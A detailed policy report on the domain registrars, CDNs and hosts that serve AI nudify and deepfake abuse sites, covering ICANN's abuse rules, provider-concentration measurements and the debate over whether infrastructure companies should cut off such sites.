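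In the same figures, ICANN rejected at most eight complaints in a year because they concerned website content. That number is a poor guide to how many victims of NCII write to ICANN, since the table includes only people who had ticked a type of DNS abuse on the form. ICANN also sent registrars no notices in those twelve months under the clause on police reports. Either registrars handle such reports well or, more likely, the police seldom complain to ICANN.

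ICANN's heaviest sanction is ending a registrar's accreditation, which it first did over DNS abuse on 27 August 2026. The registrar was Trustname, an Estonian company that advertised itself as "bulletproof". NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) reports that some domain names registered through Trustname imitated banks and a government tax agency, and that Trustname did nothing for weeks until ICANN intervened. Trustname also let customers who had seriously broken its rules move their domain names to another registrar. ICANN can terminate a registrar after three breach notices in a year, and it sent Trustname four in 78 days.

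The termination shows that ICANN will enforce the duty, but it doesn't take any names offline by itself. Another registrar takes over Trustname's customers, who keep their names at no extra cost. The duty also covers only the kinds of abuse in the definition. A registrar that dealt promptly with phishing could sell names to all 181 websites that ISD counted without giving ICANN this ground for termination. The narrow definition therefore matters most at the registrars least willing to act, since the others can drop a nudify service whenever their own terms allow it.

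ICANN has also begun to move toward reviewing companies without waiting for complaints. Its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), a plan it presented in April, would use a ranking of abuse indicators to choose which companies to review.

### Where the policy work stands in late 2026

ICANN's current policy work concerns a gap in the 2024 duty. A registrar that suspends one phishing name does not have to check the customer's other names, so a criminal with fifty names may lose only one at a time. The gap is large. In October 2026, ICANN researchers found related registrations for 56.4 percent of the malicious names they studied, according to CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations*.

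A working group of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which makes ICANN's policy for generic domain endings, published proposals on the problem on 18 August. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) would require a registrar with actionable evidence against one name to carry out an "associated domain check". The registrar would look for names that were in the same account, followed a similar pattern or shared name servers, and investigate whether the customer was using them for DNS abuse too. The check would cover only names at that registrar, and evidence that someone had hacked a legitimate site would not trigger it. As with the existing duty, the registrar would have to act promptly, with no fixed deadline.

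The main danger is that innocent customers will be blamed for someone else's abuse. Thousands of unrelated customers may share a reseller, a privacy service or a set of name servers, and the group warns registrars not to assume that they are one person. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* reports that commenters on the draft broadly supported the checks but asked for stronger safeguards against weak evidence.

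The proposal would do little about AI-generated sexual abuse. An operator might have 30 domain names in one account, one hosting a phishing page and 20 leading to nudify sites. The registrar would have to check the other 29 names, but only for the five harms on ICANN's list. Even if it found all 20 nudify sites, the new policy would not require it to act on them.

In December 2026 the checks are still a proposal. The working group has to consider the comments and write a final report, which then needs approval from the GNSO's council and ICANN's board. Governments want the rules in force before the first endings from the new application round go live, and they want registrars to verify a customer's details before a new name starts working. They called for both in a communiqué on 26 October, after ICANN's meeting in Bali, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln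 gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*. Registrars now generally have 15 days to verify those details. The GNSO has approved a second project, on safeguards for the automated connections that let customers register names in bulk, but will start it later. Neither project would add website content to the definition.

ICANN's contracts do not require a registrar or registry to offer any appeal against a suspension for abuse, even when the suspension was a mistake. ICANN's *2026-05-11 DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP1 WG* (2026) records that members of the working group considered an appeal requirement outside their task and suggested it as a future topic. The registrars and registries see no need for such a requirement, and in early November the GNSO's council had not yet decided whether to take up the topic.

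## Which companies serve AI abuse sites: the measurements

ICANN's contracts leave the decision to drop a nudify service mostly to the companies that serve it. A victims' group would have far fewer companies to persuade if a few served most of these sites than if hundreds of small providers shared them evenly. Three surveys published between July 2025 and September 2026 repeatedly found the same few mainstream companies. But the researchers had a much clearer view of which companies deliver the pages to visitors than of which ones run the image models.

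### Three surveys

In July 2025, Indicator reviewed 85 nudify sites by hand and inspected their source code. All 85 sell nudification, so there is little doubt about their purpose. The code suggested that Amazon or Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62 of them (73 percent). That figure combines both companies and both services, so it does not show how many sites each company hosted. On 53 sites, customers could sign in with a Google account.

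In the spring of 2026, ISD surveyed its wider sample of 181 sites. It had found them through ordinary search engines, so the sample omits services that advertise only in closed groups. A program collected each site's registration record, DNS entries, certificate and server headers (technical information sent with a page). Cloudflare delivered 104 of the sites (57 percent). Vercel, an American company that hosts and delivers web applications, delivered 28 (15 percent). Namecheap was the registrar for 65 names (36 percent), GoDaddy and Cloudflare's registrar had about 12 percent each, and Hostinger had 3 percent. Google's certificate issuer had certified 58 percent of the sites, and 93 sites used Google Tag Manager, a tool for loading analytics and advertising code.

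Amazon and Cloudflare have a combined share of 73 percent in the older survey, and Cloudflare and Vercel have the same combined share in the newer one. Some agreement is to be expected, because both surveys cover the same trade and probably many of the same sites. Vercel also runs largely on Amazon's servers, so one researcher may count a site under Vercel and another under Amazon.

The newest survey, Morgan, Farid and Nightingale's *The Backbone of Abuse* (2026), covers publishing sites. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reports its counts. Between 5 February and 19 March 2026, the researchers examined 400 addresses found through keyword searches and Google Alerts. Of these, 88 led to sites with AI-generated NCII, and 38 of those sites were dedicated to it. Another 11 redirected to sites already on the list, so a provider that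 acted on the keyword results alone would have been wrong about three times in four. The other addresses included gambling, travel and cooking sites that used the keywords to climb in search results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026).

The researchers focused on celebrities because they had to be able to tell that an image was fake, so galleries of unknown women are probably under-represented. They estimated that most of the dedicated sites held thousands of abusive files and more than a quarter held tens of thousands.

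Cloudflare was again the most common provider by a wide margin. On the 38 dedicated sites, it accounted for 34 of 39 DNS operator identifications, 34 of 54 CDN identifications and 33 of 43 host identifications. Google had issued certificates to 31 of the sites and accounted for 20 of 40 advertising service identifications. Proton Mail, a Swiss encrypted email service, accounted for 6 of 19 email provider identifications. Namecheap was the registrar for 27 of all 88 domain names, including 13 used by the dedicated sites.

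An identification means that the researchers' tools detected one company supplying one service to one site, so a site with two CDNs counts twice. Cloudflare has 63 percent of the CDN identifications (34 of 54), but if it appears at most once per site, it serves 89 percent of the dedicated sites (34 of 38). The second figure better shows how many sites Cloudflare could affect. On the same assumption, the tools also identified Cloudflare as host for a larger share of the dedicated sites (87 percent) than of the other 50 (62 percent).

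### What outsiders can see

Cloudflare's counts as DNS operator, CDN and host are 34, 34 and 33. They are probably so similar because customers who use Cloudflare's CDN usually let it run their DNS too, and an address lookup then names Cloudflare as the host. Cloudflare does host some websites, but the lookup can't distinguish those from sites that use Cloudflare's CDN and are hosted elsewhere.

Cloudflare also obscures who hosts lawful sites. *Cloudflare hides the hosting company*, an analysis by the web-data firm Dataprovider.com, found that four companies that manage WordPress sites route all their customers' sites through Cloudflare. A simple count in March 2026 would have listed Cloudflare as the host of over 560,000 of their domains. Dataprovider.com identified the real hosts from other technical traces, which differ from one host to the next.

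| Evidence | What it shows well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registration record | The registrar, the date and the name servers | The person behind a privacy service, and any reseller |
| Name server entries | The DNS operator | Where the files are |
| Numerical address | Whose network receives the visitors | The host, if a CDN stands in front |
| Mail entries | Who receives email sent to the domain | Whether anybody reads it |
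| Certificate | The issuer | Whether the operator or the CDN chose it |
| Server headers | The CDN or platform that delivered the page | The machines behind it |
| Page code | Advertising, analytics, sign-in buttons, payment logos, site software | Whether the accounts are active, and what runs on the server |

Google issued a large share of the certificates, but many site operators may never have chosen it. Cloudflare obtains certificates for its customers automatically, often from Google, which probably explains why ISD found almost the same percentage for both companies.

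The most serious gap in the surveys is that they cannot identify the companies that rent out the processors that run the image models. The connection between a nudify site's server and the model leaves no trace in the page code, the DNS or the registration record.

Old DNS records sometimes reveal a site's host when a CDN now hides it. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) looked up where a group of similar nudify domains had pointed in the past. Some had shared a server with thousands of unrelated websites, which shows very little, but others had been on a dedicated server with only a few domains, many of them related to deepfake pornography. This suggested a common operator and identified a host that could have shut down several sites together. The method fails if the operator used a CDN from the first day or has since moved to a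 new server.

### The replies of Google and WordPress

Cloudflare, Namecheap and Proton did not answer questions about the September study. Google told Cole it could not investigate without the specific domains. It said it prohibits advertising on such sites and blocks the ads or suspends the accounts involved. It also said it lowers the search ranking of sites that have many successful removal requests against them.

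Google's objection is reasonable, since it cannot check an account that nobody has identified, and a published list of the sites would have advertised them. But the researchers found 34 of the 38 dedicated sites within the first two pages of Google's results, which shows that Google had indexed nearly all of them. The result does not show what a person searching for a victim would see, as Novaknown warns, because some of the searches used a site's name or full address. If Google demotes sites with many removals, it must also already have a list of suspect sites to compare with its advertising accounts. Sarah Morgan, one of the researchers, wants providers to work with charities and governments that verify and share the sites' addresses, which would deal with Google's objection.

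WordPress objected to being listed. The researchers had detected its software on 24 of the 27 dedicated sites whose content management system, the program used to edit pages, they could identify. A spokesperson told Cole that WordPress is open-source software that anyone may install anywhere, and that WordPress.org neither hosts these sites nor controls their content. Hany Farid, another of the researchers, replied that WordPress.com is a hosting service. Its owner, Automattic, also offers an add-on and a CDN that can deliver images for sites hosted elsewhere, so Farid called WordPress's denial that it had any access or control "not entirely accurate" (Bot Mutiny).

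WordPress is right that the figure of 24 counts copies of a program, not customers of a company. Farid is right that some of the 24 sites could also be Automattic's customers. In many cases the page code could show whether they are, because images that Automattic delivers load from its own addresses. Until somebody counts the sites that load such images, a ranking of suppliers should not list WordPress alongside Cloudflare or Namecheap.

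### How concentrated the supply is

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. It is 10,000 when one company has the whole market and 100 when a hundred companies have one percent each. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They are concerned with prices, but here the index only indicates how many companies someone would have to persuade.

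For delivery, ISD's counts give Cloudflare a share of 57.46 percent and Vercel 15.47 percent:

57.46² + 15.47² = 3,302 + 239 = 3,541

(ISD's rounded figures, 58 and 16 percent, give about 3,600.) The other 49 sites may use small CDNs or none. They would add 15 points to the index if each had a different provider, and at most about 370 if no other provider served more of the sites than Vercel. The full index is therefore between roughly 3,550 and 3,900.

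Registrars are less concentrated:

35.9² + 12² + 12² + 3² = 1,289 + 144 + 144 + 9 = 1,586

Including the remaining 37 percent of names would bring the registrar index to between 1,600 and 1,700, if no unnamed registrar is larger than Hostinger. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration, which is a little under three for delivery and about six for registrars.

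These figures give every site the same weight, although the sites differ enormously in size. ISD estimates that the 181 sites together had 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. The largest had over 9 million, more than a fifth of the total, so whichever companies serve that one site matter more than the companies behind dozens of small ones. (The total counts a person who visits three sites three times.)

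Traffic figures depend heavily on what counts as a nudify site. ISD's top ten received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports a little over 10 million visits in October 2025 for ten of the top sites on its list. An earlier ISD study counted 21 million visits a month to 31 sites, as 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reports. Growth within a few months is unlikely to explain the fivefold difference between ISD's top ten and Indicator's. A more likely reason is that ISD's newer list includes face-swap tools and image editors, which many visitors use for other purposes. ISD's provider shares may have the same weakness, since ordinary AI start-ups also often use Vercel and Cloudflare.

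### Popularity and over-representation

Cloudflare serves many websites, so it would serve many abuse sites even if their operators were no more likely than others to choose it. Dividing its share of abuse sites by its share of comparable websites adjusts for this. A ratio of 1 means that Cloudflare's popularity explains its share of abuse sites.

The hard part is finding comparable websites. Figures from the tracking firm CipherCue, in Shopifreaks' *US infrastructure vendors serve most European company websites* (2026), put Cloudflare in front of 15 percent of company websites in Poland and 37 percent in the Netherlands, the lowest and highest of seven European countries in July 2026. With ISD's 57.5 percent, the calculation is:

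57.5 ÷ 37 = 1.6 (Dutch rate)

57.5 ÷ 15 = 3.8 (Polish rate)

Cloudflare would have served 67 of the 181 sites at the Dutch rate and 27 at the Polish rate. It served 104, so its popularity accounts for somewhere between a quarter and two-thirds of its count. Its share of the 38 dedicated publishing sites is about 89 percent, which is about 2.4 times the Dutch rate and 6 times the Polish rate.

An older comparison gives a ratio in the same range. According to the Internet Society, *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (2021) found that Cloudflare and Amazon together hosted over 30 percent of popular domains. Indicator found that 73 percent of nudify sites used at least one of the two companies, at most 2.4 times the share among popular domains. The ratio would be smaller if the companies' share of popular domains has grown since 2021.

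Cloudflare seems to be over-represented among AI abuse sites, probably by a factor of two or three, but this doesn't show that it is unusually tolerant. A gallery of celebrity deepfakes is likely to be attacked and to deliver many large files, so its operator has more reason to use Cloudflare than a plumber does. Cloudflare also protects the site for free and hides its host. A fairer comparison would use lawful pornography sites or AI image tools of the same age, but none of the three surveys includes such a group. If those sites use Cloudflare just as often, the over-representation reflects the type of website rather than the abuse.

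Namecheap registered 10.2 million of the 85 million generic domain names created in 2025, or 12 percent. Its share of ISD's sample is three times as high, at 36 percent, and its share of the publishing sites is 2.6 times as high, at 31 percent (27 of 88). GoDaddy, the largest registrar, had 14.6 percent of new names but only about 12 percent of the nudify sites.

The ratio for Namecheap is a rough estimate. Even if the 181 sites were a random sample, Namecheap's true share could be anywhere from 29 to 43 percent. An operator with ten sites probably buys most of the domain names from one registrar, so one person's choice may be counted as many as ten times. The sample also includes country-code domains, which the figure of 85 million leaves out.

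### Conventional abuse has different leading registrars

The registration totals come from a study of malicious domain names that Karen Rose and Greg Aaron of the consulting firm Interisle sent to ICANN's board in June (Interisle, 2026). They found that five registrars had sold half of the blocklisted generic domain names created in 2025. Email services, browsers and networks use blocklists of dangerous domains to protect their users.

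| Registrar | Share of new names | Share of blocklisted names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynadot | 5.8% | 12.7% | 2.2 |
| Gname | 2.9% | 12.3% | 4.2 |
| Namecheap | 12.0% | 10.1% | 0.8 |
| NameSilo | 3.6% | 7.7% | 2.1 |
| GoDaddy | 14.6% | 7.2% | 0.5 |
| All five | 38.8% | 50.0% | 1.3 |

These ratios are calculated from Interisle's counts. The five registrars with half of the blocklisted names also sold 39 percent of all new names, so the concentration is less dramatic than it first appears. GoDaddy is on the list only because it is so large. Security firms blocklisted 88 percent of the new names at NiceNIC, but NiceNIC accounts for only 2 percent of the total.

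Interisle's method is mostly sound. It took the domain names created in 2025, checked which of them professional security firms had blocklisted by 30 April 2026, and removed those that seemed to belong to hacked sites. Using new names as the denominator makes sense because criminals rarely renew theirs. But the blocklists also cover scams and other unwanted content, so the count is broader than ICANN's definition of DNS abuse. The blocklists also miss many criminal names. The FBI published a list of over 332,000 names connected to one criminal network, FUNNULL, and only 56.6 percent of them appeared on the blocklists that Interisle monitored. A registrar may therefore look cleaner than it is if its criminal customers are good at avoiding detection.

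Interisle's other headline figure, that criminals may have bought 20 percent of new domain names, is a projection. It is much less certain than the minimum of 10 percent, the share on blocklists by May 2026. Interisle expects that share to reach 12 percent by the end of the year, then adds two undetected names for every three detected ones, a ratio from ICANN's research on names registered in batches. Interisle's own studies of four domain endings found between 38 and 63 percent more names, less than the 67 percent that ratio implies.

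Blocklisted names are spread far more widely across registrars than nudify sites are. The 20 registrars with the most blocklisted names give a concentration index of about 630, and the rest could add very little. That is equivalent to about 16 equal-sized registrars, compared with six for nudify names. But a company may hold several ICANN accreditations. Namecheap also controls the registrar Spaceship, and together they account for nearly 14 percent of blocklisted names, the largest share of any seller. Gname's group holds 501 accreditations. Some registrars on ISD's list may also share an owner, in which case nudify names are even more concentrated than the index indicates.

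More importantly, the leading registrars for nudify sites and blocklisted names differ. Namecheap has three times its expected share of nudify sites but slightly less than its expected share of blocklisted names. The two businesses need different things from a domain name. FUNNULL bought long runs of numbered names, such as most of the sequence from 00001 to 99999 under one ending, and discarded them after use. A nudify operator wants privacy, an easy purchase and a name that customers will remember next month. Pressure on the registrars with the worst phishing records would therefore miss much of the nudify trade. ICANN's plan to choose companies for review by their abuse indicators would also miss much of it, because those indicators measure only the harms on ICANN's list.

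### Many names, fewer operators

Some of the 181 sites share an owner. Among the 28 sites it examined most closely, ISD found at least 12 clusters of domains with matching favicons, the small icons in a browser tab. It also found five clusters with a shared IP address, five matches between contact emails, and three cases in which the terms of service confirmed a common owner. These counts may overlap, so they can't be added together.

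These clues vary in strength. A shared support email address is good evidence of one operator, because customers' complaints go to the same inbox. A matching favicon is weaker evidence, since a company that sells nudify sites to resellers may supply the icon with the template. ISD mentions ten domains at a single Vercel IP address, but Vercel gives the same addresses to many unrelated customers, so that match shows little on its own. Nine other domains share both an address and a favicon, which is more convincing.

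Operators use these portfolios to reach different audiences. One has a second site under a similar name and three promotional accounts on X, each aimed at a different gender or sexual orientation. ISD thinks the spare domains also help operators stay online after takedowns. Suing the owners is difficult because none of the 14 companies ISD could identify was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites is registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of service are governed by Estonian law.

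A complaint about one domain name therefore usually concerns only part of a business. If a registrar puts one of the nine matching domains on hold, the other eight keep working. If their shared address belongs to a real host, that host could disconnect all nine. A registrar can get a similar result only if it can link the accounts that hold the names, and an operator can prevent that by buying from several registrars.

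ISD concludes that a few decisions by Cloudflare, Namecheap or Google could disrupt a disproportionate share of the trade. This holds for the number of sites they could reach, but much less for how severely each decision would disrupt those sites. Google issued more than half of the certificates, but revoking them would achieve little. Withdrawing Google sign-in may be more effective, because customers who use it could lose access to credits they have paid for until the operator offers another way to log in. Vercel serves far fewer sites than Cloudflare, but it often runs the site's own program and could stop it, while Cloudflare usually only shields a server hosted elsewhere.

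Namecheap's control over 65 domain names matters more than the number suggests, because a hold on a name blocks both direct visits and visits from search engines until customers learn the new name. Direct visits, mostly from people who type the address or have saved it, made up 52.5 percent of the traffic to ISD's ten largest sites, and search engines supplied another 25 percent. Cloudflare could place the same hold on about 22 names for which it is also the registrar. For the rest of its 104 sites, the most useful thing it has may be the address of the real host, which all three surveys lacked.

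An operator who loses a large provider has plenty of others to choose from. DNSArchive's *State of DNS 2026* (2026) found that roughly 40 percent of 40 million DNS zones, which are mostly individual domains, use name servers outside the major brands. Many of these servers belong to small hosts and regional registrars. ISD notes that most nudify sites use modern software that an operator can quickly set up again elsewhere, so it recommends that providers act together.

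If Cloudflare alone dropped all 104 sites and they spread evenly over ten small CDNs, with Vercel's share unchanged, each small CDN would have 5.7 percent of the sites and the delivery index would fall from about 3,540 to 570. The next complainant would have to persuade eleven companies to act against sites that two had served before, and some of the eleven might have no abuse desk. Before Cloudflare drops a site, it should therefore give the evidence and the host's address to the people who will have to pursue the site.

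## Whether infrastructure companies should judge content

Cloudflare serves more than half of the nudify sites that ISD counted, and it could stop serving them at any time. Whether it should is part of an older dispute about infrastructure companies cutting off sites over their content, which companies and campaigners have argued mostly in cases involving neo-Nazi and harassment sites. The dispute rests on a distinction between content and infrastructure. A social network chooses and arranges its users' posts, so most people accept that it also removes some. A registrar, CDN or backbone carrier provides a service that sites need regardless of their content, and visitors rarely know the company exists.

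### Four positions

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, is the best-known advocate of the view that companies providing infrastructure to websites should stay neutral about their content. More than fifty organisations signed *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content*, a statement from the EFF's Protect the Stack campaign. The signatories ask infrastructure companies not to intervene over content, whether or not a government is pressing them to, "subject to rare exceptions" that the statement does not list.

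The Internet Society's *A Policy Framework for Internet Intermediaries and Content* (2025) makes the narrower demand that lawmakers neither hold registrars, hosts and CDNs liable for what other people publish nor make them control it. It argues that companies at risk of liability would accept only customers they had vetted, and that responsibility should lie with whoever posted the material. But the Internet Society doesn't ask companies to keep every customer, and it defends the right of companies that host users' posts to enforce their own rules.

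EFF's view is less absolute than its campaign suggests. EFF (2022) sorts services by whether a site that loses one has a realistic alternative. It classes undersea cables and the internet's basic protocols as essential, and certificate issuers, payment processors and app stores as nearly essential. CDNs and security services usually are not, and EFF corrected an earlier post that had treated them as infrastructure. The ranking omits registrars and hosts. By the same test, they are probably closer to CDNs because a site's operator can choose among hundreds of them, although changing registrar does not restore a domain name that is on hold.

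Cloudflare holds that a company's duty depends on the service it provides. Its fullest account of this view, *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, by chief executive Matthew Prince and his colleague Alissa Starzak (31 August 2022), divides the company's products into three groups. Cloudflare may remove content it hosts if the content is illegal, harmful or in violation of others' rights. Where it only shields a site from attack, it acts on legal orders, sanctions, and content that is illegal in the United States, such as CSAM. For core services such as DNS, it generally fights even court orders, because a restriction there takes effect worldwide.

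This policy may already cover some of the sites in the surveys. Cole notes that publishing AI-generated NCII, or threatening to, is a federal crime in the United States, so a gallery of such images seems to be the kind of content Cloudflare says it stops protecting. A nudify tool is a less clear case, because that crime involves publishing the images, not making them.

Others see action by infrastructure companies as a last resort. CIRA (2023), the registry for .ca, would accept interference only in extraordinary circumstances and when no reasonable alternative exists. ISOC Italy (2026), the Italian chapter of the Internet Society, would also prefer a neutral network but allows exceptions for clear and evident risks to the public. Both were writing about blocking by internet access providers. By the same reasoning, a registrar or a CDN would act only after the site and its host had failed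 to.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, argues for a duty to refuse some customers. ADL's *Keeping the Lights On* (2026) accepts a "scalpel approach" for sites that mix harmless and harmful material, but wants companies to stop serving sites devoted to violence. ADL argues that referring complaints to the host assumes good faith at every level, and that extremist sites often choose bulletproof hosts because those hosts don't act in good faith. Cole reports that Morgan, Farid and Nightingale criticise the suppliers of NCII sites on simpler grounds, which are that these companies' own terms already forbid illegal use.

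ADL and those who want infrastructure companies to act only as a last resort would agree on what those companies should do once a host has refused to act. They disagree about how long a victim must wait before turning to an infrastructure company, and about who must show that asking the host is pointless.

### Three sites that Cloudflare dropped

Cloudflare's principles have had three public tests. In August 2017 it ended service to the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that had published an attack on Heather Heyer, the woman who died at the far-right rally in Charlottesville. Prince wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the tipping point was a claim by the site's team that Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. In an email to staff, quoted in New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017), he wrote that the people behind the site were "assholes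 and I'd had enough."

But in the public post Prince also argued that companies lack the legitimacy to decide what stays online, and that due process requires decisions to be public and not arbitrary. Cloudflare explained its decision publicly and with unusual candour, but the decision was still arbitrary, because no customer could have known in advance that insulting the company was grounds for termination.

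Two years later Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a largely unmoderated forum, after a gunman who had apparently posted there killed 23 people in El Paso. This time Prince offered a test, writing in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that Cloudflare would not serve platforms that are "lawless by design" and directly inspire tragic events, even if they keep to the letter of the law. Prince expected the forum to return through a competitor, as the Daily Stormer had, and wrote that Cloudflare had solved its own problem but not the internet's.

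In Cloudflare's August 2022 policy, Prince and Starzak disowned both decisions, writing that the company should not have the power to end protection for such sites and that having used it did not prove the company right. Three days later, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment campaigns, many of them against trans people. The ADL links at least three suicides to the site.

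Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) justifies the exception by citing an immediate threat to human life. Threats on the forum had escalated over 48 hours, and police in several countries were moving too slowly. Cloudflare denied acting directly because of a public campaign against the forum, but said the campaign had made the forum's users more aggressive. It called for an emergency procedure that would let infrastructure companies work quickly with legal authorities. No such procedure existed, so Cloudflare decided alone. The forum was soon back online with other protection.

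In five years, Cloudflare gave three reasons for dropping customers: an insult to the company, lawlessness by design, and an emergency. A nudify service fits only the second, which Cloudflare has since abandoned. The harm from such a service rarely looks like an emergency, because it is spread across many women who do not know one another and cannot easily start a campaign. A company that departs from neutrality only in a crisis will tend to act against sites in the news. Prince and Starzak mention thousands of demands a day to drop customers, most of which get no press.

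Recent practice has been no more consistent. For a 2026 study, ADL reported several extremist sites to Cloudflare. Cloudflare acted against one, a neo-Nazi publisher, and then restored its service.

### Blunt tools and inexpert judges

Most infrastructure companies cannot remove a single page, so critics of intervention expect them to take down lawful speech along with unlawful speech. EFF argues by analogy that nobody asks the electric company to cut off a whole house because someone committed a crime in one room. The analogy suits a forum with many users but is less useful for a service used entirely for abuse. Cloudflare makes a similar distinction among its own hosting customers. Prince and Starzak write that a platform with millions of shops does not automatically lose its service because one shop breaks the rules.

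Lack of expertise is a better reason for restraint. Large social networks make bad mistakes even though they have big moderation teams and can see the context of a post. Protect the Stack describes how Instagram, while trying to stop opioid sales, closed the account of PharmacyChecker, which helps patients compare online pharmacies and sells no drugs. A registrar with a small abuse desk would probably do worse. When ADL reported two ISIS websites to Cloudflare, the company asked for more proof, although both home pages prominently displayed ISIS symbols and propaganda. ADL treats the reply as evasion, but it is equally consistent with Cloudflare being bad at judging content.

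Some judgements are easy, however. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, quotes an advertisement from a case in San Francisco, where Louk is a deputy city attorney. The nudify site asked men why they would waste time "taking her out on dates" when they could use the site to get her nudes. Nobody needs special training to understand what that site sells. Mistakes are much more likely when a company works through a long list of suspected sites, such as the keyword results that Morgan, Farid and Nightingale sifted. Lack of expertise is therefore a good reason not to act on keywords or unchecked lists, but a weak reason to keep a customer whose front page makes clear what it sells.

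### Accountability and precedent

Prince's most persistent argument is that nobody elected Cloudflare. Prince wrote in 2019 that commercial success doesn't give the company the political legitimacy to decide which content is good and bad, and that companies users never see cannot apply their rules transparently. Protect the Stack adds that an infrastructure company usually cannot leave a notice where the missing material used to be. CDNs are an exception. When Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, it put up a page with a link to its reasons.

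But keeping a customer is also a decision, and it is even harder for outsiders to check. Most of the abuse reports Cloudflare receives concern services that pass content through without hosting it. ADL found that Cloudflare leaves most private complaints about those services out of its transparency reports. The comparison with a public utility also has limits. Prince and Starzak write that a telephone company doesn't disconnect people for saying awful things. But telephone companies usually have legal duties to serve the public, whereas Cloudflare's terms in 2017 allowed it to drop any user at its sole discretion. EFF advises businesses not to compare themselves to utilities if sites can stay online without them.

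The objection to infrastructure companies judging content is strongest when the public disagrees about the material. Louk describes opposition to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as bipartisan and nearly universal, so a company that refuses to serve a nudify site is hardly imposing its own morality on everyone else. It could still get the facts wrong, which is a reason for fair procedures rather than neutrality.

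Many opponents worry more that cutting off one site will invite demands to cut off others. Prince and Starzak report that after Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, authoritarian governments made far more attempts to get it to stop protecting human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own justification. EFF imagines the attorney general of a state that bans abortion pressing a carrier to interfere with sites that help women get abortions.

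The evidence for such an effect is thin. Prince and Starzak give no numbers and do not say whether any of the demands succeeded, and Protect the Stack repeats Cloudflare's account without adding to it. The mechanism is still plausible, and how far a precedent reaches probably depends on how the company words it. Any government can call its critics reprehensible, but a rule against tools that undress real people without their consent would be of little use to it against a newspaper.

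A rule against sexual material in general would be much more dangerous. In 2018 Cloudflare refused to serve Switter, a platform where sex workers could find and vet clients. The company attributed this to its attempts to understand FOSTA, a new American law against online sex trafficking. EFF notes that Cloudflare and the technology press wrote far less about this decision than about Kiwi Farms, although people in Switter's position seldom have good alternatives. Anyone drafting a rule about nudify services can learn more from the Switter case than from the Daily Stormer case about the mistakes to avoid.

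### Exposure to attack and paid complicity

Cloudflare makes a further argument about companies that protect sites from attacks. Prince and Starzak write that ending this protection is like telling the fire department to ignore fires in the homes of bad people. In 2017 the first demands to drop the Daily Stormer came from hackers, who asked Cloudflare to "get out of the way" so that they could knock the site offline. Clara Sorrenti, a trans activist whom Kiwi Farms had targeted, led the campaign against that forum. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, campaigners saw Cloudflare as the ideal pressure point because the forum would be vulnerable to attacks without it. Withdrawing protection would therefore have punished the forum partly by exposing it to illegal attacks.

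Many sites that need such protection are ones few people would want to lose. Freedom House's *Cyberattacks as a Tactic of Digital Transnational Repression* (2026) cites Cloudflare data in which exiled journalists and media outlets face malicious activity at four times the rate of media organisations overall.

This is a serious argument for keeping attack protection widely available, but it does not apply to hosts or registrars. A host that closes an account takes the site offline without any attacker being involved. Besides protecting a site, a CDN also delivers the operator's pages and hides the host from people trying to complain.

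Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* also describes action through the company's security services as ineffective, since the material stays with the host. This seems to conflict with Cloudflare's claim that the power to end service is too great for a company to hold, but the two claims can both be true of different customers. Kiwi Farms had people who could adapt a free program to filter out attacks, although this slowed its pages. A small group of activists might have nobody with the skill to do so. For a nudify operator with paying customers, losing Cloudflare is more likely to raise costs than to force the site offline.

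The argument from complicity concerns the supplier's own conduct. ADL rejects the idea that Cloudflare merely passes content through, because Cloudflare's servers store copies of pages and deliver them to visitors. Prince and Starzak answer part of this. They say that most customers pay nothing, and that when a site opposed to LGBTQ+ rights bought protection, Cloudflare donated all the fees to an organisation that supports those rights. Donating the fees gives up the profit, but Cloudflare still helps the site operate. Likewise, if a nudify site's CDN gave its earnings to charity, a woman whose picture came from the site would gain nothing.

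Complicity also requires knowledge, and ISD had no evidence that the suppliers knew about the sites in its survey. A supplier that has received a specific complaint with good evidence can no longer claim ignorance. Stricter terms of service do not guarantee that a supplier will keep abusive sites off its service. ADL cites Amazon's cloud business and Vercel as better examples because both ban content that promotes violence or other serious harm, but ISD's survey shows that Vercel also serves nudify sites.

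### When the site sells an act

Almost all of these arguments come from disputes about speech, in which someone writes a post, a forum displays it, and a distant infrastructure company must decide whether to keep carrying it. The Internet Society therefore wants to protect companies from liability for content that others create and to leave responsibility with the person who posted it.

A nudify service makes the image itself and charges for it. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* describes monthly subscriptions and prepaid coins, which are common ways to pay for software. Even under the Internet Society's principle, the operator is responsible because, as Offlimits argued, its own software produces the image. A host that closes such a site stops a business from providing a service, and no customer loses a place to express an opinion.

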